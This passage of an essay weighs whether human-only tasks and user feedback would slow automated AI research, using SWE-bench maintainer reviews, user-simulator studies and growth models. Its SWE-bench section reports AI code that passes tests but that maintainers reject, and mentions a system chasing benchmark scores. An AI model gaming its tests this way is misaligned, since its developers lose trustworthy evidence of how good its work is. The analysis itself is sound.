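A halt to construction would mostly affect compute that labs expect to use later, so it would hardly slow a software intelligence explosion that ran for a few months on existing chips. But if progress needs ever more compute, blocking construction today could slow automated research in a few years. A lab also can't fully prepare for an election result.

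Trust in particular people may also matter. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its business risks. A more capable model would help little if officials or investors stopped trusting the person who runs the company.

### Writing the pitch and signing it

A share offering shows the difference between having the skill to do a task and having the standing to do it. Anthropic's prospectus was over 400 pages long, and Mowshowitz describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate. AI can already draft much of that boilerplate. It could also prepare answers to investors' questions and estimate what price they might accept.

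An AI system that drafted a company's securities filing could not take legal responsibility for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the people who receive legal papers on its behalf. Under US securities law, a company's chief executive and most of its directors must sign such a filing, and investors can sue the signers over false statements in it. The risk of being sued gives investors a reason to believe the document. An AI system has no money to lose in a lawsuit, so its signature would not reassure them in the same way.

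Particular people also hold the authority to approve large deals. Anthropic's founders own a company whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and an independent trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Under these arrangements, an AI system could not commit Anthropic to a large deal without human approval, however well it negotiated.

Regulators took part too. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency that oversees share sales. It filed the public version on 26 October, had to wait 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, and couldn't sell any shares until the registration took effect. Trading began on 19 November, 171 days after the announcement, and faster drafting would have shortened only part of that time.

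Those 171 days probably didn't slow research, because Anthropic had more than $100 billion to spend while it waited. The same process could have slowed research at a lab that was nearly out of cash. Such a lab might raise money privately instead, which doesn't require the same review, but its board and the investors would still have to agree.

A lab can reduce these delays by deciding in advance what its AI systems may do. For example, its board could give them a monthly budget for renting extra compute and review the spending afterwards. This would work well for small, frequent purchases. Directors are unlikely to approve a contract worth tens of billions of dollars in advance, because a mistake could bankrupt the company. The supplier's directors would also want time to examine the deal.

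## Does AI research need feedback from users?

Customers give a lab feedback on how well its models work, as well as revenue. A lab that kept its best model to itself would lose that feedback. Whether this would slow automated research depends on what the lab uses the feedback for.

### Three uses of people's responses

A lab building an AI system that sells software by email could ask people to rate the system's emails. Typically, a person reads two replies to the same customer and picks the better one. After thousands of these choices, the lab trains a second model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the sales system to write replies that the second model scores highly. The lab uses these ratings after the main training run, when it shapes the system's behaviour. The ratings measure which emails people like to read, and those may not be the emails that win sales.

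The lab could also do user research at the start of the loop to help choose its goals. The lab might learn from interviews that sales teams already write good emails but forget whom they promised to call back. It would then train the system to keep track of promises instead.

Or the lab could count how many customers buy. Real outcomes show whether a skill works, and a lab can use them to test a finished model or as the reward during training. But they are slower and noisier than ratings. A large sale can take months, and a customer may refuse because of a budget cut unrelated to the email.

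### Reed's case for deployment

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a lab needs real outcomes for most skills. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects that a lab automating its research in isolation would produce models that keep improving on the lab's own tests without becoming much better at tasks such as managing a large company.

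Reed begins by claiming that AI systems become good at what they practise. He points to how uneven their abilities are: they outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to work as lawyers. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes one failure that someone noticed in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that labs still add abilities piece by piece.

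Reed says that most jobs lack material for AI to practise on. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that start-ups have not published the conversations in which they raised money. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs are in that position now.

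More efficient learning would not solve this, because a model that needs a thousandth as many examples still needs some. Reed doubts that simulated practice would help either, partly because AI researchers couldn't judge success at a task they didn't yet understand. He concludes that AI will learn skills such as selling or governing only as companies deploy it throughout the economy and customers agree to share the results. Labs could instead rebuild parts of the economy themselves, for example by running factories whose workers wear cameras, but he expects that to be slow and expensive too.

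### Preferences that nobody has revealed yet

Reed's other reason for doubting simulation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Hayek argued that a central planner can't match a market because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and shows up only in what they do. Reed argues that a simulator likewise can't know whether customers would buy a new product at a given price. A lab couldn't buy the answer from a private database either, because in Reed's view it doesn't exist until someone makes the offer.

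The argument that AI research needs user feedback is most convincing when users face a new choice. Supermarkets predict next week's milk sales quite well without asking anyone, because past purchases are a good guide. So the need for feedback depends mainly on how well people's past words and actions predict their response to something they haven't seen before, which researchers can measure.

Reed illustrates the problem with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within minutes of facing real opponents. A computer could do better by playing thousands of games against itself, but it would learn how its copies play, and Reed's friends may play differently. The example is therefore better evidence against simulating people than against simulation in general.

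### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Reed's main empirical example is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source software. He writes that the human maintainers who decide which changes enter a project would reject almost half of the submissions that the automatic graders accept. The graders are ordinary software tests, although Reed describes them as AI.

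The figure comes from METR (2026), which recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each AI model's approval rate by 68% to allow for disagreement among reviewers. After this adjustment, the share of AI changes that maintainers would accept was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

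Some rejected changes broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. These would still be failures in an automated lab, but better tests could catch more of them without asking anybody. Other changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Conventions exist largely so that other people can read the code, and they would matter less if AI systems did most of the reading.

Reed also infers from the study that AI can raise its test scores without producing more acceptable code. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. The next model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly improved code quality. Over the whole period, acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR called this weak evidence, and the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted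 only models that were the best available at their release.

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the measured gap is probably out of date. Even so, a test score can overstate usefulness when the people who receive the work care about things the tests don't measure.

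### A lab can be its own customer

The research loop may not need outside users even if Reed is right about selling and governing. Much of AI research can be checked by running code, and Reed makes an exception for coding, where he thinks Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. When an Anthropic engineer is unhappy with an agent's code, the company finds out without having to release the agent.

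*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, suggests that a lab could use this advantage by recording what its researchers do, since they work by typing, and training models to imitate it. The lab could also train models on the whole cycle from idea to code to experiment to result, which would teach them which ideas are good. That is harder because the result may arrive long after the idea. The delay comes from the experiments, so a better relationship with customers would not shorten it.

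The essay and Reed agree that labs will automate AI research before most other work. The essay expects labs to automate other jobs quickly after that, since until then those jobs are a distraction except as a way to earn or raise money. But Reed expects the other jobs to take a long time because each one needs its own data.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between these. It divides future progress into three phases. First, larger training runs bring AI up to human level at AI research. Research ability then rises very rapidly inside a data centre, while ability at distant economic tasks may rise much more slowly. AI becomes expert in thousands of particular fields only in the third phase, by learning from data specific to each. One of Forethought's examples is a finished spreadsheet, which doesn't show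 the steps an expert took to build it. Reed describes the same missing record of work, but Forethought thinks it will slow an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

### Could a better learner skip most of the practice?

People don't need millions of trials to become competent salespeople. If automated research produced an AI that learned new skills on the job at least as quickly as people do, it might need only a short period of practice in each new field. The data would still have to come from the world, but a lab would need far less of it and could collect it after the burst of fast research.

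Reed answers that a lab could not design such a learner in isolation, because comparing learning methods requires a varied set of real problems to try them on, as evolution had. This is a good objection to a perfect learner, but it is weaker against a good one, because a lab has plenty of problems that it can score by itself. It could train a learning method on mathematics and some kinds of software, then see how quickly the method picks up an unfamiliar programming language or game.

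A method that did well on that test might still learn slowly from people. A program returns the same error every time, but a buyer who dislikes an offer may say nothing or give a polite excuse. Experiments run only on computers can't settle how much of the method's learning skill would carry over to people, but a small trial with real customers could give a lab a fair idea.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

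Labs already use AI in place of some human raters, for example by having one model judge another's answers against written principles. They also use AI to simulate users, so they can test an agent over a whole conversation without recruiting people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 scenarios and talk to an AI customer-service agent. They then had 31 AI models play the same customers. On a 0 to 100 scale of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of people, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

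The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with about 15% for people, and wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also gave all the details up front and rarely got angry. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. A lab that trusted the simulation would conclude too early that its agent was ready.

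GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by about 55% of the length of the scale. The benchmark's automatic check looks only at whether the agent left the right entries in a database. People thought the agent had succeeded in about 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and had not fully succeeded in 33% of those that passed. However, the human customers were paid to act out a script, and someone who really needs a refund might behave differently from both groups.

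Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another in that role changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. A lab might easily mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer test, based on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed the sessions with nine agents, and the researchers checked whether the simulated users' reactions ranked the agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The best agreement was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random ordering. This means the simulator ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents as people did.

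That may be good enough to choose between a strong agent and a weak one, but it is less useful for detecting the small improvements that make up most of AI research. Using a newer model did not by itself fix the problem. The simulator with the best agreement used GPT-5 mini, while one that used the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, although the two also followed different instructions.

Some of the mistakes would mislead a lab badly. One person had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. In the replays, one agent delivered the image files, and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". The researchers also planted ten kinds of fault in the simulators, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three sets of checks from earlier methods caught only five or six of the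 ten, and simulators that accepted broken work got higher combined scores than normal ones. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, so a lab can at least find out when its simulated users are unreliable.

These tests also bear on Reed's claim about preferences. Several of the simulators worked from a profile of the real user's preferences that an AI system had drawn from that user's session, so they were replaying preferences already revealed. Even so, one simulated user chose a channel about strange internet behaviour where the real user had picked alternate history. Nothing in their shared opening request pointed to either.

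### Can AI predict one person?

Companies have proposed simulating particular people as well as typical ones. A digital twin is an AI model given a large amount of information about one person so that it can answer as that person would. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from more than 500 answers per person predicted that person's other answers with about 72% accuracy. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, and the twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

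*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found much weaker results across a large set of studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people, and were only modestly more accurate than a generic model's. The more favorable result can also be true, because a model can be accurate without using any information about individuals. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes is 70% accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where most models stayed close to the population's average.

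A company can often choose between two designs using averages alone, but averages are much less useful for making a sale, because one particular buyer has to agree.

### Interviews run by AI

It is easier to use AI to ask the questions than to answer them. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either a trained human or a small AI model running on a local computer. In the 41 interviews they analysed, the AI asked more than twice as many questions in a similar time and elicited about 65% more text. Almost all the answers were on topic. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few interviews they could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They discarded the first day's four AI interviews because the system had malfunctioned.

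The model followed a fixed list of main questions and improvised only the follow-ups. That suits a company that knows what it wants to ask, but the most useful finding in user research is often something nobody thought to ask about. This experiment did not test whether AI would notice such a finding. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports a similar comparison and cautions that the comparison does not show AI can replace expert interviewers.

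Most people seem willing to talk to an AI interviewer, though not always keen. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 38% of the 66 people interviewed about software work leaned towards a human interviewer and 20% towards the AI, while the rest chose the midpoint. The question was ambiguous, so the exact numbers don't mean much. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI ran a 123-question phone survey, and 86% of those who finished it called the experience neutral or positive, but people who hung up early didn't rate it.

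An AI interviewer could speak to a thousand users in an afternoon if that many were available, so the lab could do in days what takes a small research team months. The lab would still need real people to answer, but each would spend half an hour, and the interviews could all run at the same time.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues built a model in which research can speed up without most useful abilities improving faster. It separates narrow capabilities, *C₁*, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, *C₂*, which raise economic output. Both depend on algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as a lab needs less compute to train a model of a given ability. *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers increase *A*.

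The model uses elasticities. Write ε(X, Y) for the percentage by which X rises when Y rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, with no extra people or compute, if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. The product is the loop through AI researchers. It multiplies the effect of better algorithms on narrow ability by how much narrow ability speeds up the search for better algorithms. *C₂* doesn't appear, so on this model an AI could be very bad at sales without slowing the loop.

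For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the model needs

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d ln ε(C₂, A) / d ln A > 1

The new term, a "superelasticity", measures how the gain in broad ability from better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. It is negative if a shortage of real-world data makes each improvement help less than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the superelasticity is −0.3. The first condition holds, since 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 > 1, but the second fails, since 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 < 1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then make algorithmic progress about 15% faster and growth in broad ability about 7% slower, so the lab's research would keep accelerating while its sales agent improved more and more slowly.

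So people who expect a fast research loop can be right that it doesn't need users, and Reed can be right that fast research won't quickly produce a great negotiator. The model doesn't determine whether the superelasticity is negative. For AI capabilities in general, the researchers' best guess is that it is close to zero, because scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen steadily with computing power. But Reed distrusts benchmarks, so this is unlikely to persuade him.

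Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics and most coding, which have plenty of economic value. It might also quickly become broad, because a system working only to raise its benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning after release.

Broad ability can also affect the loop through revenue and, in a fuller version of the model, through the new data that economic growth generates. If research can't speed up much without more chips, a lab whose models stop improving at work customers pay for may eventually have to slow its research.

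### When would the loop have to wait for users?

Human ratings are unlikely to be on the critical path. A lab needs some way to tell a model how to behave, but it can collect many ratings before a burst of fast research and use AI judges for much of the rest. The main danger is that AI judges are too generous when they rate what an agent is like to deal with. This matters less for agents that deal only with other agents, although a lab would still want people to check their behavior.

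User research matters for products. A lab trying to improve its own training algorithms is its own user, so it can postpone studying what customers want. It can also use AI to interview them. If the lab must keep selling products to buy chips, user research becomes more urgent, but running interviews in parallel should keep the delay short.

Nobody can collect real outcomes in advance, by contrast. Customers' responses to last year's sales agent are only a rough guide to how they will respond to next year's, and the simulated customers tested so far are too agreeable to replace real ones. Building an AI that is good at selling probably requires real outcomes, so they are on the critical path for that goal, but the algorithmic loop can do without them.

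How much time user feedback adds depends on the skill. A lab with a million customers could test a support agent in a million conversations in one day. It could run a thousand contract negotiations at once, but if each took three months, it would still wait three months to learn which succeeded. Learning whether an AI governs well could take years, and few governments would agree to a trial.

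## How much can a small human-only share slow the whole loop?

Suppose AI could do 95% of AI research, and the other 5% consisted of settling disputes over compute, approving large training runs and persuading outsiders. Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 20 times. But the law assumes that the lab needs the same amount of every kind of work as before. A real lab might move its coders onto the remaining 5%, or run more experiments to make up for slow approvals. In economists' models that allow for both, the limit ranges from no speed-up to more than two thousandfold.

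The human-only share is the fraction of research tasks, weighted by their importance to output, that AI cannot do at a given time. It includes both human-facing tasks and technical work that AI can't yet do.

### The Baumol effect

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides economic activities into two groups. In manufacturing, new machines and methods keep raising output per hour, and buyers don't care how much labour went into an air conditioner. In the other group, the labour is the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and an audience would object to any attempt to make the performance more efficient.

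Horn players' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or the players would eventually take factory jobs. So concerts keep getting more expensive relative to air conditioners. Buyers may respond by going to fewer concerts. Baumol thought something similar had already happened to stately houses, which cost so much to run that even the wealthy had lost interest in them. Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, later found the same pattern in US industry data for 1948 to 2001, where sectors with little technological progress had rising relative prices and falling relative output.

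If buyers insist on the same mix of goods, the slow activity absorbs more and more of the workforce. Baumol showed that an economy with a constant workforce then grows at the rate

g = r / (1 + K e^(rt))

where *r* is the growth rate of productivity in the fast activity, *K* is the starting ratio of workers in the slow activity to workers in the fast one, and *t* is time. As *t* increases, *g* falls towards zero.

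The same thing would happen to a lab that needed technical work and work with people in fixed proportions. Suppose its staff initially spend 5% of their time on work with people, which never gets faster, while their productivity at technical work doubles every year.

| Years | Research output, relative to the start | Share of staff time spent on work with people | Growth in output over the next year |
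|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 17% | 70% |
| 4 | 9.1 | 46% | 37% |
| 6 | 15.4 | 77% | 13% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 93% | 4% |

By the eighth year, the technical work is 256 times as productive as at the start, but the lab produces less than 19 times as much research. This is the Baumol effect, in which slow but necessary tasks take a growing share of the cost and increasingly limit overall growth. The lab could partly escape this by doing without some of the slow work. If it needed only half as many meetings per result, the limit on its output would rise from 20 to 40 times the starting level.

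### Research as a set of tasks

Baumol assumed that the slow activities would stay slow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones instead model machines taking over one task after another. Each takeover leaves more workers for each remaining task, but it also spreads the same stock of machines over more tasks, so it raises output only when machines are plentiful. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

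If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow at a steady rate while the human share of tasks falls towards zero. In one example, workers end up with almost no tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the economy needs the few tasks that only they can do.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied this kind of model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote research output as

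R = [ ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

*R* is total research output and *r(i)* is how much of task *i* the lab gets done. The integral runs over all the tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.05 is 5% of them. The elasticity of substitution σ, which earlier described compute and labour, here measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and the least-done task determines the output. When σ is 0.5, *R* is the harmonic average of the *r(i)*, which low values pull down sharply.

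### The ceiling on research output

Take a lab with *L* human staff and no AI. If they spread themselves evenly, each task gets *L* units of work and total output is *L*. AI then takes over a share *a* of the tasks, and the lab has so many AI workers that it can do an unlimited amount of each. Because σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an unlimited *r(i)* contributes zero to the integral and those tasks drop out. The staff all move to the remaining 1 − *a*, where each task now gets *L* / (1 − *a*). Output is therefore

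R = [(1 − a) × (L / (1 − a))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli proved that the lab cannot exceed this ceiling however it divides its people and compute. With a human-only share of 5%, the lab can produce at most 20 times as much research as before when σ is 0, which is the limit from Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 400 times. At 0.61, the value he used for his main estimate, it is about 2,170 times.

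The ceiling rises with σ because the lab can make up for scarce human work by doing more of everything else. For example, if researchers can approve only a few training runs, the lab could run extra small experiments to choose those runs better.

### When coders can't become fundraisers

This ceiling generously assumes that when 5% of the tasks remain, the lab moves everyone onto them, so each task gets 20 times as many people as before, all equally good at it. That is plausible if coders move from writing code to checking experiments. It is much less plausible if the remaining work is winning over investors or settling a dispute between two senior researchers. Some of this work, such as negotiating a deal, is also hard to divide among 20 times as many people.

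Tadepalli's paper doesn't work out the case in which staff cannot move, but it follows from the same formula. Suppose the people who already did the human-only tasks carry on as before and nobody joins them. Each remaining task still gets *L* rather than *L* / (1 − *a*), and the ceiling becomes

R = L × (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the most research the lab could produce in each of the two cases, as a multiple of its output without AI.

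| Human-only share | Can staff move to the remaining tasks? | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 20 | 400 | 2,170 |
| 5% | No | 1 | 20 | 108 |
| 1% | Yes | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |
| 1% | No | 1 | 100 | 1,340 |

With a 5% human-only share, a lab whose staff can't move to the human-only work does research 20 times more slowly than one whose staff can, at every value of σ. If its staff can't move and σ is 0, AI doesn't speed up research at all, because the lab needs as many investor meetings per result as before and holds no more of them.

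Most labs would be somewhere in between. If one in ten of the freed staff could do the remaining work well, 2.9 times as many people would be doing it as before, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 58 times. Hiring would also raise the ceiling. If none of the freed staff could move into the remaining work, a lab that had tripled its number of good fundraisers and managers before automating everything else would triple its ceiling.

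No lab has unlimited AI workers, so a lab may never get near the higher ceilings. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people and enough compute for 50,000 AI researchers, with σ at 0.5 and a human-only share of 5%. If the staff can move to the human-only work, the lab produces about 26 times as much research as it did without AI, which is almost as much as if AI could do everything. If they can't move, it produces about 12 times as much. With a million AI researchers, output rises to about 230 times the original level if staff can move, but only about 19 times if they can't. A small human-only share therefore slows research much more when AI workers are abundant than when they are fairly scarce.

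### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Changing σ from 0 to 0.61 moves the ceiling more than changing the human-only share from 5% to 4%. According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated σ for the tasks of AI research. His 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, and draws on how easily machines replace workers in general.

Some evidence comes from research in other fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites a study he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor did of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that tasks were complements in every field, and the median field's estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But they measured how teams' output depended on their members, and AI and human workers may combine differently.

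Benjamin Jones also cites the effect of past computing advances. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and notes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These decisions are mostly matters of research taste, so the example is good evidence for bottlenecks in research but not in work with people.

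Benjamin Jones used σ = 0.5 to calculate how much AI could speed up a research field. He assumed machines already do half the research tasks and account for a third of spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, with the rest needing equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

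Research speeds up much more when AI takes over tasks that people do now than when it gets better at the tasks it already does. With infinitely productive AI, automating a quarter of the human tasks would make research 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, and at half it would need to be almost infinitely productive. If AI took over 60%, machines would need to be only about 100 times as productive as today, and if it took over 80%, about 10 times.

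These figures assume that the lab can use the money it saves to hire more people for the remaining tasks at the usual wage. If it couldn't, and those tasks got no extra effort, the same method would give 15 times instead of 225 times, and 2 times instead of 4 times. A field whose last human-only task is a long negotiation would probably be closer to the lower figures.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a still lower σ of 0.3 for the whole US economy. They call the slow tasks weak links, because the weakest one limits output. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5 and by 0.9% if it were 0.3. Doing the same for half of all paid labour, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18% at σ = 0.3.

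Jones and Tonetti also considered an economy in which machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people always have to do the other 5%. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which has the same exponent as the ceiling for a lab whose staff can't move between tasks. The exponents match because they hold the output of the untouched tasks constant. With σ at 0.3, the factor is about 3.6. A lab with the same σ whose staff could move would have a ceiling of about 72.

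A σ of 0.3 may be too low for an AI lab, because a lab can often make up for a weak idea by running more experiments, while a country can't make up for a shortage of food with better software. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti from an AI optimist, disputes how much weak links will constrain growth. It also predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, which is a separate disagreement, since someone can think weak links constrain growth a lot and still expect machines to remove them quickly.

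### A share that stays fixed and a share that shrinks

A human-only share that never falls would eventually stop the acceleration, even if the ceiling it set were very high. Tadepalli described AI progress with a standard equation:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI technology and *Ȧ* is how fast it rises. The constant δ sets the scale. When λ is below one, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If the human-only share is fixed, *R* can't exceed its ceiling, so the percentage growth rate of *A* has to fall as *A* rises.

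The rate of progress can take a long time to fall. Suppose a lab's past research adds up to ten years of work at its present pace, and AI then raises its output 20-fold and keeps it there. If we ignore duplicated work, technology at first grows 20 times as fast as before. After six months the lab has doubled its total research, and technology is growing 10 times as fast as it did originally. After 18 months it is growing 5 times as fast, and after about nine and a half years it is back to its original rate. Progress slows from the moment the lab reaches its ceiling, so by the strict definition this is not a software intelligence explosion, though people living through the first two years might not see much difference between the two.

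Simulations by Jones and Tonetti also suggest that a permanent human share can go unnoticed for a long time. They compared an economy where people must always do 3% of tasks with one where machines eventually do everything. They ran the comparison twice, first with machines improving as fast as they have across American business, then with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

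At the ordinary pace, an economy that eventually automates every task and one in which some essential tasks always need people grow almost identically for 75 years, and growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. Much later, growth explodes in the first economy, while in the second it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. At the computer industry's pace, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Early acceleration in a lab would therefore be weak evidence that the last few human-only tasks won't matter.

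The dates are less reliable than the general pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each year, and they describe this as a heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' advantage over people in the business sector would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

### Two conditions for an explosion

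If the human-only share keeps shrinking, the ceiling keeps rising. At σ = 0.5, each halving of the share quadruples the ceiling when staff can move and doubles it when they can't. Tadepalli assumed that the share falls as technology improves, and that AI also gets cheaper to run:

a = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = c × A^η

Here ν is the research work that AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and *c* is a constant. When *A* rises by 1%, the human-only share falls by μ% and ν rises by η%. With the number of staff and the amount of compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are true:

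λη > β (the efficiency condition)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (the capability condition)

The efficiency condition requires the AI workforce to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, and the capability condition requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but takes over new tasks too slowly, the lab runs into the Baumol effect. If AI takes over new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the lab has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more work, and research output stops growing.

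Work with people affects the capability condition, which also depends on whether staff can move. Substituting the lower ceiling into Tadepalli's model changes the condition to σλμ > (1 − σ)β, which is always harder to meet than the original because σ is below one.

### What Tadepalli measured

Tadepalli turned each condition into a ratio that has to exceed one. The efficiency ratio compares how fast AI gets cheaper to run with how fast labs add research staff. He estimated the fall in cost by combining four earlier estimates, with half the weight on the price of running models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Dividing his central estimate of efficiency growth by his estimate of staff growth gives 1.07. The staff figures appear to cover whole companies, so if research staff grew more slowly than total staff, both ratios would be higher.

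Calculating the capability ratio requires an estimate of how fast the human-only share is shrinking, but nobody has published a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic released only the totals from its automation index. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

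To convert the horizon into a share of work, he assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He estimated how working hours are divided between short and long tasks from 96 software and research tasks that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. The number of hours in longer tasks falls off in a regular pattern, and by this estimate each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI still can't do.

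Some of the growth in the time horizon came from larger training runs, which a software explosion couldn't depend on. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth to better software. At that rate, a human-only share of 5% would fall to about 1.6% in a year without extra compute. The capability ratio is 3.45, well above one.

He then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges he considered consistent with the evidence:

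| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on his choice of ranges and on data from a period when compute was also growing. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. On these numbers, the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to prevent an explosion than the human-only share is.

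That conclusion partly depends on the staff being able to move. If they can't, the capability ratio has to be multiplied by σ, which lowers it from 3.45 to about 2.1. With his other central estimates unchanged, the ratio falls below one if σ is less than about 0.43. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used, it would be about 0.6. If staff can move, the central estimate stays above one even if σ is 0. So whether the capability condition is the easy one depends on how interchangeable the tasks are and how interchangeable the people are, and nobody has measured either in an AI lab.

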